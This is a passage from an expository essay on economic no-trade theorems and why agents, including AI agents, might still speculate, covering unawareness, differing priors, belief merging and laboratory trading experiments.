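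Neeman shows that agents can still trade when *p* is arbitrarily close to 1 and the chance of error is arbitrarily close to zero, because larger stakes make up for the smaller doubts. With an error rate of 0.1% and stakes of 10,000, for example, each agent would still expect to gain 0.43. A risk-averse agent might refuse, because the contract is worth its price in state 1 only on average. Neeman's result covers risk-averse agents only if they tolerate enough risk.

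Before observing anything, neither agent expects a profit. The buyer expects to gain 0.4 from the seller's errors and to lose 0.4 through its own. In state 1, neither agent makes a mistake by trading, and the trade transfers nothing on average. The transfers happen in states 2 and 3, where one agent has made an error.

Neeman points out that suspecting errors is enough for agents to trade, even if nobody makes one. If the errors never happen, both agents are wrong about the 0.43. Experience would correct them only slowly, since even at a true error rate of 1%, the buyer would profit from a seller's mistake only about once in 2,500 opportunities.

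How agents trade also matters. Neeman notes that a handshake makes a trade common knowledge, whereas a market maker who matches separate orders does not. If both sides had to confirm, a seller that had accepted by mistake in state 2 could withdraw, and the buyer would lose its reason to trade. Software agents can confirm easily, but this helps only if the second check doesn't repeat the first error.

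Agents who do not know each other's strategies can trade even when their rationality is common knowledge, because each may be wrong about when the other will accept a trade. Neeman finds this explanation less satisfactory for agents who deal with each other repeatedly, since each is likely to learn how the other behaves.

### Not noticing what is missing

Geanakoplos (2021), in *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus*, argues that most people take signals at face value and often don't notice when nothing happens. In this they are more like Dr Watson than Sherlock Holmes, who in one story finds the vital clue in the fact that a dog did nothing in the night. For example, it is easy to add up the cost of a basket of goods, but much harder to work out what weather around the world must have produced those prices.

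An information partition cannot represent this kind of reasoning, because it puts each state in exactly one group. For each state, Geanakoplos instead lists the states the agent would consider possible, and lets these lists overlap. One of the paper's examples has three states, with probabilities 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7. The states could describe a shipment. The port sends an all-clear unless there is a fire, and the weather service sends one unless there is a storm. The agent uses the messages it receives but doesn't notice when one is missing.

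| State | Prior | Messages received | States the agent considers possible | Payment to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire at the port | 2/7 | Weather | Fire, safe | −1 |
| Safe arrival | 3/7 | Port and weather | Safe | +1 |
| Storm at sea | 2/7 | Port | Safe, storm | −1 |

If there is a fire, the agent rules out a storm and gives safe arrival a probability of 3/5, so it expects to gain 1/5 from an even-money bet on safe arrival. It expects the same gain if there is a storm, and is certain of winning if the shipment is safe. It therefore accepts the bet in every state, but wins only three times in seven and loses 1/7 on average.

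A counterparty with the same prior and no messages correctly expects to gain 1/7. It learns nothing from the agent's acceptance, because the agent always accepts. Only the agent is mistaken. It applies Bayes' rule correctly to the states it considers possible, but it has the wrong list of states. Without any messages, the agent would have refused the bet.

Other people's money is not always there for the taking when an agent overlooks something. In another of Geanakoplos's examples, scientists would detect gamma rays if the ozone layer were disintegrating, but wouldn't notice their absence if it were intact. They are therefore either certain that it is disintegrating or in doubt. Geanakoplos proves that agents with a common prior cannot speculate in equilibrium if their errors satisfy three conditions, which the scientists do:

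- The agent never rules out the true state.
- If it knows something in one state, it would also know it in every other state that it then considers possible.
- Any two of its lists of possible states either have no state in common, or one contains the other.

The shipping agent fails only the third condition, because "fire, safe" and "safe, storm" overlap and neither contains the other. Geanakoplos interprets this condition as being about memory, and an agent satisfies it if it always remembers facts in the same order, even if it remembers more of them at some times than at others. An LLM agent that reads a file from the top and sometimes stops early would satisfy it, but an agent whose search tool returns only the favourable reports might not.

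Betting also requires a less serious reasoning error than agreeing to disagree does. The shipping agent is certain of the state when the shipment is safe, so it gives an event the same probability in every state only if the event is certain or impossible. It and its counterparty agree about those events. Their probabilities for any other event cannot be common knowledge, so they cannot agree to disagree, but they can still bet with each other every time.

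Risk aversion doesn't necessarily prevent such bets. In *Speculation Under Unawareness*, Galanis (2018) gives a similar three-state example in which two agents with logarithmic utility share a prior and start fully insured, but both still prefer to bet.

Galanis also cites Brandenburger and colleagues, who show that in correlated equilibria, a broad class of equilibria, agents with different priors can behave exactly like agents with a common prior who make these errors in processing information, and vice versa. An observer who sees only the trades may therefore be unable to tell which explanation is right. The explanations still differ on who is at fault, because under a common prior, one agent is losing by a standard both share.

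### Not having thought of something

The shipping agent would understand its mistake if someone pointed out the missing message, but another agent may lack the idea altogether. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (Fritz and Lederman, 2016) distinguishes three meanings of "unaware": not attending to something, lacking the concepts to think of it, and being unable to process a statement about it.

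Fritz and Lederman also construct a trade between an inattentive Alice and an uninformed Bob. An asset pays 1, 5, 7, 5 and 1 in five equally likely states. In the first state Alice considers the first three possible, and in the last state she considers the last three possible, so in both cases she values the asset at 13/3. In the middle states she knows it pays 5 or 7. Bob values it at its average payoff, 3.8. In every state, both would therefore agree to Bob selling it to Alice for 4.

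Galanis models agents who are unaware of some possibilities by giving each level of awareness its own set of states, with fewer distinctions at lower levels. In one example, two investors share a prior that three outcomes are equally likely. Investor 1 is aware of everything but has no information. Investor 2's awareness varies with the outcome.

| Outcome | Outcomes investor 2 considers possible | Payment to investor 1 | Investor 2's expected gain |
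|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | +1 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 2 | −1.5 | 3/2 |
| 3 | 2 and 3 | +1 | 1/4 |

Investor 1 always expects to gain 1/6, and investor 2 always expects to gain at least 1/4. But under their common prior, investor 2 loses 1/6 on average.

Investor 2 has one set of issues in mind under outcome 1, another under outcome 3, and both under outcome 2. Anyone who knew this could tell the outcome from the issues investor 2 had in mind. Investor 2 cannot do this itself, because it doesn't know that there are issues it has failed to think of.

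Both investors always want this bet, but this is not common knowledge. Under outcome 1, investor 2 believes that investor 1 considers it possible that investor 2 has no information. With no information, investor 2 would expect to lose 1/6 and would refuse the bet. Galanis proves that, with a common prior, unawareness never makes it common knowledge that everyone expects to gain from a bet. Ruling out other kinds of trade requires further conditions.

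| Kind of trade | What rules it out under unawareness |
|---|---|
| A bet that everyone is commonly known to favour | A common prior |
| A bet that everyone always favours | A common prior, if an agent's level of awareness would add nothing to its other information |
| Speculation in equilibrium | A common prior and a correct view of one's own payoffs, if awareness adds no information or grows along a single path |
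| A commonly known improvement on an efficient allocation | No shared awareness beyond what the payments depend on, or beliefs about familiar events that don't vary with awareness |

Awareness grows along a single path if an agent always acquires ideas in the same order. Galanis's counterexample is someone who sometimes knows basic mathematics without physics, sometimes physics without mathematics, and sometimes relativity, which requires both.

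The last row of the table doesn't require a common prior. This example shows what can happen when its conditions fail. Two investors each own half of everything and think two outcomes are equally likely. This allocation is efficient. Then both think of a new issue but disagree about how it affects the outcomes, so one now gives the first outcome a probability of 4/5 and the other 2/3. By their own beliefs, both would gain if the more confident investor received 0.56 of the total under the first outcome and 1/3 under the second.

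The two investors could not have placed this bet earlier, because neither had thought of the issue. Even the most complete contracts that agents could sign at the start do not cover ideas they have not had yet, so each new idea can start another round of trade. This could matter for AI agents that keep encountering new subjects. Both investors may have reasoned well from what they had in mind, although at most one can be right about the odds.

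Galanis's agents never suspect that they are missing something. An agent with that suspicion might turn down a bet that looked good. Galanis reports that Board and Chung found no trade occurs if everyone believes they are unaware of something, or if everyone believes they are unaware of nothing. Trade can occur when agents differ on this.

### Fitting beliefs to a report

An agent might receive a report that one event is twice as likely as another, or that the true probabilities match one of two forecasts, without learning which states are possible. To apply Bayes' rule, the agent would have to know how likely such a report was in each state. Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Inertial Updating with General Information*, study agents who don't know this. These agents accept the report and, of the beliefs it allows, adopt the one closest to their prior.

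What counts as closest depends on how an agent measures distance. For a prior μ and a new belief π, Alice uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure from information theory, and Bob uses another:

Alice: the sum over states of μ × ln(μ/π)

Bob: the sum over states of μ × (1 − √(π/μ)).

Both measures give the same answer as Bayes' rule when a report says that an event has occurred. They also agree with each other when the report gives an event's probability or a range for that probability. But suppose a scientific panel reports that one of two candidate forecasts is true.

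| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Alice's distance | Bob's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared prior | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| First candidate | 0.3 | 0.375 | 0.325 | 0.0241 | 0.0059 |
| Second candidate | 0.335 | 0.405 | 0.26 | 0.0238 | 0.0061 |

Alice adopts the second candidate and Bob the first, so they now disagree about state 2. Each starts with 5 units of a good in every state, and each one's utility is the square root of consumption. Dominiak and colleagues show that both would prefer an allocation that gives Alice 4.81, 5.30 and 4.81 units in the three states and Bob 5.19, 4.70 and 5.19. This is the same as Alice buying 0.49 of a contract from Bob, where a full contract pays one unit in state 2 and has a price of about 0.39 units.

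Alice would value the trade only as much as a certain gain of about 0.006 units, and Bob as much as one of about 0.003, so even a small fee would stop them from trading. But the disagreement can also arise from reports that don't offer two candidates. If their prior over three states were 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and they learned only that the first two were equally likely, Alice would leave the probability of the third at 0.30 and Bob would raise it to 0.31.

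Dominiak and colleagues call both agents Bayesian in an extended sense and conclude that Aumann's agreement theorem fails here. But Alice and Bob have a common prior only over the three states, whereas Aumann's theorem needs one that also covers the reports they might receive. Dominiak and colleagues also show that almost any rule for revising beliefs fits Bayes' rule under some assumption about how likely each report is in each state. One could therefore attribute the trade to different priors, by describing Alice and Bob as ordinary Bayesians who disagree about when the panel would issue such a report, much like Morris's Alice and Bob, who disagree about the accuracy of a signal.

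Dominiak and colleagues would reply that nobody has probabilities for every report a panel might issue, particularly when the source is an opaque one, such as an AI system. They cite an experiment by Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid in which people received recommendations from an AI. A version of their model, in which people move only part of the way towards the report, accounted for 91% of the predictable variation in how people revised their beliefs, compared with 42% for a modified form of Bayes' rule.

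Neither Alice nor Bob has broken a rule that the other follows. Alice has paid too much if the first candidate is true, and Bob has sold for too little if the second is true. Neither has reason to treat the other's offer as a warning, because both have read the same report and Bob's willingness to sell shows only how he measures distance.

### Limits on computation

Li and Deng ask whether limited computing power can cause trade between agents who hold the same beliefs. Their model starts from an ordinary game in which each player moves once. In the "unfolding game" built from it, each player commits to an endlessly repeating sequence of moves and receives the average payoff over the whole sequence. The sequences repeat because a machine with finite memory and no new input must eventually return to an earlier internal state. Li and Deng call the length of the repeating block the agent's rationality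 level. They have in mind agents such as LLMs, whose weights stay fixed while they act.

The paper's main theorem concerns two agents whose levels grow without limit while the relative gap between them shrinks to zero. The agents can reach a Nash equilibrium in every two-player game with finitely many moves if and only if, from some point on, their levels always differ. Here, an equilibrium means that the most either agent could gain by switching to another sequence shrinks to zero.

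In matching pennies, suppose the player who wins when the coins match repeats heads-tails, and the other repeats heads-tails-tails. Over six rounds, each wins three times. The first player could win two thirds of the time by switching to always playing tails, a gain of 1/6. With longer repeating blocks, both players can get closer to an even mix of heads and tails, and the possible gain from switching approaches zero.

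If the blocks have the same length, one player wins at most half the time and could switch to winning every round. It could therefore gain at least 1/2, however long the blocks become.

Li and Deng then let agents use shorter blocks than they are capable of. In matching pennies, one player can then always gain at least 1/3 by switching strategies, whatever the players' levels. The player using the longer block could match the other's block length and win every round, so it gains more than 1/3 if it was winning less than two thirds of the time. If it was winning at least two thirds of the time, the other player was winning at most a third, and could win at least two thirds by reversing all its moves.

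These results are about equilibrium, and the conclusion about trade depends on defining "trade" as the absence of equilibrium. The no-trade theorem doesn't justify that definition, because agents can also trade in equilibrium, as Harrison and Kreps's contrarians and trend followers do.

The lack of an equilibrium also does not imply an exchange. Li and Deng interpret it as persistent strategic adjustment, but their players choose their sequences once and never respond to what happens. If matching pennies itself counts as a bet, the players bet in every round whether or not their levels are equal.

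Players also cannot opt out of matching pennies, whereas a trade requires both sides to agree. Suppose a bet between two agents takes place only if both accept it. If both always refuse, neither can gain by switching, because the other's refusal still prevents the bet. Agents with identical levels can always refuse at any block length, so they have an equilibrium without trade. Li and Deng prove only that identical agents fail to reach equilibrium in some games, and a game of voluntary betting need not be one of them.

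Their warning that slightly unequal AI agents could cause a "silence of the market" therefore doesn't follow. They do show that an agent locked into the same cycle as its opponent can be exploited by anyone who knows its sequence. In a real market, that would give the predictable agent a reason to stay away.

The players have no private information, so neither can infer anything from the other's willingness to trade. A computational limit could produce speculative trade between agents with a common prior only by interfering with this kind of inference. An agent that runs out of time before working out why B is offering to sell at 0.4 will buy in every state and lose 0.05 on average.

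## Whether different beliefs are reasonable and survive shared evidence

In the rain bet, one agent started with a 0.7 probability of rain and the other with 0.4. Both forecasts can be reasonable responses to the same evidence only if rational agents may have different priors. In that case, two reasonable agents can bet against each other, and how long they keep betting depends on how quickly shared evidence brings their forecasts together.

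### Must rational agents share a prior?

John Harsanyi gave the classic argument for a common prior in the 1960s. As QuantEcon summarises it, two rational agents with the same information and reasoning ability will assign the same probabilities, so any disagreement must come from different information. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, attributes to Aumann the similar view that agents have a common prior if their rationality is common knowledge.

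Whether different beliefs are reasonable depends largely on what "rational" means. Economists usually mean consistent, as in Leonard Savage's theory of choice, which derives each person's utilities and probabilities from that person's choices. By this standard, two agents can both be rational even if one starts by giving an event a probability of 0.7 and the other 0.4. Morris, in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory* (1995), asks why economists then let utilities differ between people but not probabilities.

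Harsanyi's side therefore needs a further standard for choosing one prior. Morris doubts that there is one, and gives an example in *Speculative Investor Behavior and Learning* (1995). A new company pays a dividend each period with a fixed probability, and investors have no data about that probability. One investor treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Another uses Harold Jeffreys's prior, which puts more weight near 0 and 1 and gives the same answers whether the investor works with probabilities or odds. Both start by giving a dividend an even chance. After one dividend, the investor with the uniform prior puts the chance of another at 2/3, and the Jeffreys investor puts it at 3/4. Both priors are respectable ways to express ignorance, and Morris knows of no test of rationality that would reject either.

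Morris argues that an investor should take another investor's different prior as a sign of knowledge it lacks only if some stable process generates new companies and the other investor might know more about that process. If the company is new in ways that no one could predict from past companies, the other investor's prior is not evidence of anything.

Economists also complain that without a common prior "anything can happen" in a model. Morris calls this a double standard, since differences in taste and in private information give modellers just as much freedom. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* also aims to show that the complaint is wrong.

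An agent's tastes can affect its bets in the same way as its prior. An agent that gives rain a probability of 0.7 and values money equally in all weather will accept the same small bets as one that gives rain a probability of 0.5 but values a dollar at 1.4 on a wet day and 0.6 on a dry one. Hanson mentions this equivalence in a later blog post, *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, but thinks it settles nothing, because calling an event unlikely is different from caring little about what happens in it. Evidence can help distinguish the two, since a run of dry Saturdays should change an agent's forecast but not its tastes.

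### Where a prior comes from

Hanson's own argument for a common prior concerns how agents get their priors. Suppose two siblings put the probability of rain at 0.7 and 0.4 only because one inherited a gene for optimism and the other a gene for pessimism. Which sibling got which gene was random and had nothing to do with the weather, so neither seems to have a reason to trust their own number more than the other's.

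Standard models can't express this thought, because they treat every agent's prior as common knowledge from the start. Hanson adds an imaginary earlier stage, at which an agent does not yet know which priors it and the others will receive. The agent's beliefs at that stage are its pre-prior, *q*. Hanson's "pre-rationality" condition is that, for every event E,

*q*(E, given who received which prior) = the agent's own prior probability of E.

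So an agent's prior must match what it would have believed if it had started out not knowing which prior each agent had received, and then found out.

Suppose the optimistic sibling thinks that rain would be just as likely if the two had received each other's genes. This violates the condition, which requires *q* to give rain a probability of 0.7 as things are and 0.4 after the swap. To keep its prior of 0.7, the sibling must believe that rain is more likely in the situations where it is born an optimist. It must also believe that, given its own prior, the other sibling's prior provides no further information about rain. The pessimist would have to believe the same about itself, and they can't both be right.

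Hanson's main example is two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. Each would have to think that whatever formed their own prior was correlated with the size of the universe, and that whatever formed the other's was not. But genes and upbringing, which shape people's priors, aren't correlated with the size of the universe.

The argument doesn't determine which prior the siblings should share. They could settle on 0.4, 0.55 or 0.7, as long as the gene made no difference to the answer. The argument also depends on the pre-rationality condition. An optimist could reject that condition by replying that they would have been wrong if they had been born a pessimist. Hanson's post gives the example of someone who learns that a probe randomly changed their prior a few minutes ago and would probably want to reverse the change. This reasoning is convincing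 when there is an earlier prior to return to, but less so for someone whose whole outlook came from one upbringing and who therefore has none.

### Priors that come from training

Hanson wrote about people, but the argument may apply more strongly to AI agents, because developers know a good deal about the process that produced an agent's prior. Suppose a developer trains a language model twice on the same texts and changes only the random numbers that set the initial weights and the order of the texts. One version gives rain a probability of 0.7 and the other gives it 0.4. The random numbers have nothing to do with the weather, so this case is almost exactly like the siblings' case. A version with this information could satisfy Hanson's condition by using a forecast that doesn't depend on the random numbers, such as the average over many training runs. If both versions did this, they would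 have no disagreement to bet on.

A model trained on decades of weather records may well forecast better than one that wasn't, and its forecast would have been different if the weather had been different. Hanson would count this difference in training texts as a difference in information, so the model without the records should defer to the one with them. If each was trained on something useful that the other wasn't, both should revise their forecasts. Different training texts therefore don't justify a bet between agents that know what the other was trained on.

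A developer might also make a model more cautious because users complained that it sounded overconfident. If that adjustment changes the model's forecasts, it has as little to do with the weather as the siblings' genes do.

An agent has the strongest reason to trust its own prior when its developer trained many versions and kept the one that forecast best. This process favors accurate priors, at least on the kinds of question tested. But if the other agent's developer did the same, neither agent's origin is a reason to favor its own prior over the other's, and the agents would do better to compare their forecasting records.

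This argument concerns what agents ought to believe. An agent may not know how its developer trained it, and one that does can't easily work out what it would have forecast after a different training run. Agents that ignore the argument can still trade with each other.

### Two observers of one coin

Suppose, then, that two agents do have different priors. Observer H expects a coin to favour heads, as if it had already seen eight heads and two tails. Observer T expects the reverse, as if it had seen two heads and eight tails. Statisticians write these priors as Beta(8,2) and Beta(2,8). After *h* heads in *n* further tosses, their probabilities of heads on the next toss are

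H: (8 + *h*) / (10 + *n*) and T: (2 + *h*) / (10 + *n*).

The gap between them is 6/(10 + *n*), whatever the tosses turn out to be.

| Tosses seen | H: next toss is heads | T: next toss is heads | H: coin favours heads | T: coin favours heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 10, with 5 heads | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 990, with 495 heads | 0.503 | 0.497 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

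At first, each observer would expect to gain 0.3 from a bet on the next toss at even odds, but after 990 tosses the expected gain would be 0.003. A fee of 0.01 on each side would have ended the betting after 290 tosses.

H and T take much longer to agree on whether the coin favours heads. Ten tosses halve the gap between their forecasts for the next toss but hardly change their views on this question. After 990 tosses, H gives a probability of 0.54 to heads coming up in more than half of the next 1,000 tosses, and T gives it 0.44. If they traded a contract on that result at 0.49, each would expect to gain about 0.05. Agents that have almost stopped disagreeing about single events can therefore still trade on long series of them, despite the fee.

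Firmer priors would make H and T learn more slowly, as they would the buyer of the rain contract. If H had started with a prior equivalent to having seen 8,000 heads and 2,000 tails, and T with the reverse, their estimates of the probability of heads after the same 990 tosses would still be 0.77 and 0.23.

### What merging requires

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general theorem about the merging of beliefs in 1962. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* states and proves it. Two agents, P and Q, assign probabilities to infinite sequences of observations. Suppose Q considers impossible every event that P considers impossible. Then Q is certain that the largest difference between their probabilities for any future event will shrink to zero as they watch the same sequence. If they consider the same events impossible, both are certain of this.

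The proof uses the ratio of the probability that Q gave to the observations so far to the probability that P gave them. Whenever the two agents disagree about the next observation, seeing it changes the ratio. The theorem's condition ensures that the ratio converges to a positive, finite number, which can happen only if the disagreements fade. For H and T, the ratio approaches (*p*/(1 − *p*))⁶, where *p* is the long-run share of heads. If *p* is 0.6, the probability that H gave to the tosses ends up about 11 times the probability that T gave them.

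Two agents can fail the condition even if they agree on which finite runs of tosses are possible. Suppose one is certain that the probability of heads is 0.30 and the other is certain that it is 0.75. Both consider every finite run possible, but each rules out the long-run share of heads that the other is sure of, so they disagree by 0.45 about every toss forever. Harrison and Kreps's investors, who never revise their probabilities, are in much the same position. In *Convergence of opinions*, Vovk (2023) proves a version of the theorem that also covers such cases. Under this version, either the two forecasts converge or at least one forecaster is discredited. In the coin example at least one must be discredited, because the long-run share of heads can't be both 30% and 75%.

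Sometimes one agent rules out values that another considers possible. Werner (2026), in *Understanding Speculative Bubbles*, discusses investors who each treat all probabilities in a range as equally likely but use different ranges. If one investor's range is 0 to 1 and the other's is 0.6 to 0.8, the second investor is certain that they will come to agree. But if the true probability is 0.5, the second investor's forecast settles at 0.6 and the first's at 0.5.

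The theorem doesn't cover H and T watching a fair coin, because each gives zero probability to the long-run share of heads being exactly one half. Their forecasts still converge, because both come to depend almost entirely on the observed share of heads.

Agreement can also be slow, and it need not grow steadily. QuantEcon simulated two observers who began at 0.11 and 0.89, with each coin's bias drawn from the sceptic's prior. The largest difference between their probabilities for any future event still averaged 0.49 after 500 tosses and 0.30 after 2,000. In another of its examples, one agent thinks five states equally likely. The other rules out state 1, gives states 2, 3 and 4 a probability of 0.2 each, and gives state 5 a probability of 0.4. Their probabilities for any event differ by at most 0.2. If they then learn that the state is 1 or 2, the first agent gives each a probability of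 0.5 and the second is certain of state 2, so their probabilities for each state now differ by 0.5.

*Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time* (Miller and Sanchirico, 1997) finds that if chance picked agents' priors, almost no pair would satisfy the condition, and the agents would have no chance of ever agreeing even about the next observation. In the simplest case, chance picks a separate forecast for every possible history. Such agents aren't really learning, since their forecast after 990 coin tosses has nothing to do with how the coin landed. But the result also covers a population in which each person is certain of a fixed bias and different people are certain of different ones.

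Their earlier paper, *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"* (1996), gives a proof of Blackwell and Dubins's theorem that they think shows why assuming the theorem's condition amounts to assuming agreement. They are right that Bayesian updating produces agreement only if the priors meet some condition. But random priors describe language models poorly, because two models trained on many of the same texts will have much in common, including some mistakes, before they see new evidence.

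### A price premium that fades

In Harrison and Kreps's model, investors pay extra for the right to resell a share because each expects to find a more optimistic buyer later. Morris keeps the ban on short selling but lets investors learn from the dividends. His investors are the two discussed earlier in the example of the new company, one with the uniform prior and one with Jeffreys's.

A share with only two dividends left shows where the premium comes from. Ignore interest, and suppose each dividend is 1 or nothing. Both investors give each dividend an even chance, so both think the share is worth 1 if they keep it. If the company pays the first dividend, the Jeffreys investor will then pay 3/4 for the share. If it doesn't, the investor with the uniform prior will pay 1/3. Either investor would therefore pay

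1/2 × (1 + 3/4) + 1/2 × 1/3 = 1.04

for the share at the start. The extra 0.04 exists even though they agree completely on what the share is worth now, because they expect to disagree later.

When dividends continue indefinitely and the interest rate is 5%, Morris calculates a premium of 8% at the start, and QuantEcon's recalculation gives just under 9%. The premium then shrinks as the company's record grows. After *s* dividends in *t* periods, the investors' probabilities are (*s* + 1)/(*t* + 2) and (*s* + 1/2)/(*t* + 1). These differ by less than 0.04 after 10 periods and by less than 0.005 after 100, even if the company has paid every time. The premium never disappears completely, because a long enough run of good or bad luck could always make the other investor the more optimistic one.

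If H and T were the investors, there would be no resale premium. H's forecast is higher than T's after every possible record, so H buys all the shares and never sells them. The price is what H thinks the dividends are worth, which is too much if the true probability is 0.5. Morris proves that a premium exists unless one investor is the most optimistic after every possible record. The size of the initial disagreement is therefore a poor guide to the premium, which is zero for H and T, whose forecasts start 0.6 apart, and 8% when the forecasts start out equal.

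Trade can continue even as the premium disappears. In Morris's model, the shares change hands whenever the number of dividends crosses half the number of periods. If the true probability is 0.5, trade continues forever, though the gains investors expect from it shrink towards zero. If it is 0.6, the number of dividends eventually stays above half the number of periods, and the Jeffreys investor keeps the shares.

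Morris thinks this explains why newly listed companies often look overpriced. He cites Ritter's finding that they did 17% worse than the market on average in their first three years. After controlling for industry, Ritter found that the initial overpricing was 34% for companies less than a year old and 4% for those over 20 years old. We would expect this pattern if investors disagree less about companies with a longer record. But young and old companies also differ in other ways, so the pattern doesn't establish that different priors are the cause.

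### When agents disagree about what evidence means

Blackwell and Dubins's theorem concerns what agents observe. They can agree about every future observation and still disagree about what lies behind it. Suppose two agents each give an even chance to a chemical plant being safe. They also agree on how often inspections will find no fault:

| | Strict inspectors | Lax inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Safe plant | 70% | 95% |
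| Unsafe plant | 20% | 70% |

One agent is 90% sure that the inspectors are strict, while the other is 40% sure. Both think the inspectors' strictness is unrelated to the plant's safety. After thousands of inspections, 70% have found no fault, so either the plant is safe and the inspectors are strict, or the plant is unsafe and the inspectors are lax. The first agent now gives the plant a 90% chance of being safe, and the second gives it 40%.

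The two agents began in agreement but came to disagree about whether the plant is safe after seeing the same evidence. More inspections won't resolve the disagreement, because both agents expect 70% of those to find no fault too. They could bet on whether the plant is safe if something else, such as an independent audit, will eventually settle the question.

A disagreement about the strength of evidence is easier to resolve. Werner describes a model by Harris and Raviv in which investors share a prior about a final dividend but react more or less strongly to public news. For example, a piece of good news might double one investor's odds of a high dividend and triple another's, while bad news divides the odds by the same factors. From an even chance, one piece of good news raises their probabilities to 2/3 and 3/4, and one piece of bad news lowers them to 1/3 and 1/4. After five more good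 pieces than bad, the probabilities are 0.97 and 0.996. The investors end up agreeing if the news keeps favoring the same outcome, but until then, the more optimistic investor changes whenever the balance of news switches between good and bad. Werner reports that a laboratory experiment by Palfrey and Wang, based on such differences in interpretation, found strong evidence of speculative bubbles.

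### Agents that learn in different ways

In the cases so far, everyone applied Bayes' rule. Zimper (2007), in *Half empty, half full and the possibility of agreeing to disagree*, studies agents whose learning has a built-in bias. They have ordinary probabilities but don't fully trust them, and an optimist and a pessimist fill the remaining doubt differently when evidence arrives. If *m* is the ordinary Bayesian posterior for an event, the optimist will pay *d* + (1 − *d*)*m* for a contract that pays 1 if the event happens, and the pessimist will pay (1 − *d*)*m*. The weight *d* depends on how probable the evidence was beforehand. If the initial doubt is 10%, split evenly between hope and fear, then

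*d* = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.9 × prior probability of the evidence).

| Prior probability of the evidence | Bayesian posterior | Optimist's price | Pessimist's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

Any particular long record is improbable, so an agent's bias toward optimism or pessimism can grow as evidence accumulates. Two agents with the same prior and information can then trade if one is an optimist and the other a pessimist. Zimper shows that if both have the same bias, they can trade only when their information differs.

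The bias is easy to detect because these prices aren't ordinary probabilities. The optimist in the last row would also pay 0.92 for a contract that pays 1 if the event doesn't happen, as long as it considers the contracts one at a time. The two contracts together pay 1, so anyone who sold it both would make 0.84. A developer could check an AI agent for this flaw by asking it to price opposite contracts.

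Agents can also learn differently without any bias. Liang (2020), in *Games of Incomplete Information Played By Statisticians*, considers a buyer and a seller who study the same records of past goods. Each good has several attributes, measured from −1 to 1, and is worth 1 if every attribute falls within its acceptable range and 0 otherwise. Neither trader knows the ranges. They may start from any prior over them, and each knows that the other's belief also fits the data.

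Liang finds that when goods have 10 attributes and the traders have records of 20 goods, there is a 0.99 probability that the data are consistent with beliefs under which the seller would try to trade. In that example, a good is valuable only if all 10 attributes lie within 0.1 of zero. Only about one good in ten billion meets that standard, so the records will almost certainly show 20 worthless goods. The seller's good has every attribute equal to zero. Without misreading the data, one trader can conclude that it is worthless like the rest, and the other that it belongs to a rare valuable kind missing from the records.

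The 0.99 is an upper limit on how often trade could be reasonable. The lower limit is zero, because the traders might happen to agree. The upper limit falls to zero as the records grow if the number of attributes is fixed, but rises towards 1 as attributes are added to a fixed number of records. Liang also shows that when agents may use too wide a range of learning rules, no amount of data is sure to bring all their beliefs close together. For example, whatever the number of tosses, H and T could have started with priors firm enough to keep them far apart afterwards.

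Liang cites Acemoglu and colleagues, among others, for the point that agents' beliefs about the facts can converge even if their beliefs about one another's beliefs do not. This matters for the no-trade arguments, which depend on what each agent knows about the other.

An AI agent that forecasts lawsuits or product launches is usually more like Liang's traders than the observers of the coin, because hundreds of details may be relevant to the outcome and few past cases resemble the new one. Two agents with the same archive could therefore disagree widely about such questions while giving nearly identical forecasts of whether it will rain on Saturday.

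## What AI agents do when they trade with one another

Researchers have begun to put AI agents into laboratory markets that economists designed for people. The results from human traders are a useful baseline because people often trade even in games where the no-trade argument applies exactly.

### People in games they should refuse to play

Carrillo and Palfrey (2011), in *No trade*, studied a game in which a seller owns an asset whose value depends on two private signals, one seen by the seller and the other by the buyer. The asset is worth the same to both, so one can gain from a sale only at the other's expense. Carrillo and Palfrey prove that rational players won't trade. In the laboratory, people traded between 19% and 35% of the time, depending on how the signals determined the value and on the trading rules.

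For example, suppose a buyer and a seller each see their own number, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The asset is worth the sum of the two numbers, and the price is 100. A buyer who sees 60 may reason that the seller's number averages 50, so the asset is worth 110. But a seller who reasons in the same way sells only if its number is below 50. Among such sellers the number averages 25, so the asset is worth 85 and the buyer loses 15 on average. If both sides make this mistake, they trade a quarter of the time. A buyer who allowed for the seller's cutoff would buy only with a number above 75. A seller who allowed for that new cutoff would sell only with a number below 12.5, and so on until nobody trades.

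Economists call a player's beliefs "cursed" if the player knows how often others act but underestimates how much those actions depend on the others' private information. An earlier version of the paper, Carrillo and Palfrey (2007), reports that cursed beliefs explain some of the behaviour, and that buyers usually gained at the sellers' expense. Cursed beliefs are probably not the whole explanation. Erev, Gilat-Yihyie and colleagues (2015), in *On loss aversion, level-1 reasoning, and betting*, examined betting games in which the players lose money as a group. People often bet even when limited reasoning and a dislike of losses both implied they should refuse.

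Practice helps if the feedback is clear, as Angrisani and colleagues found in their market with little noise.

### Copies of one model trade with each other

In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) built a market in which AI agents have little reason to trade unless they disagree. Each agent starts with 100 units of cash and 4 shares. Cash earns 5% interest each period, and each share pays a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability. After 20 periods, the experimenters buy back every share for 14. A share bought at 14 therefore earns 0.7 a period on average, or 5%, the same as cash.

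The agents' instructions include all of this, including that a share is always worth exactly 14, and tell every agent to maximise its final wealth. In each period, the agents forecast the price at several dates and submit orders, and an auction then sets one price for all trades. Agents cannot borrow or sell short. They also write notes to themselves about their plans and what they have learned, and read them in the next period.

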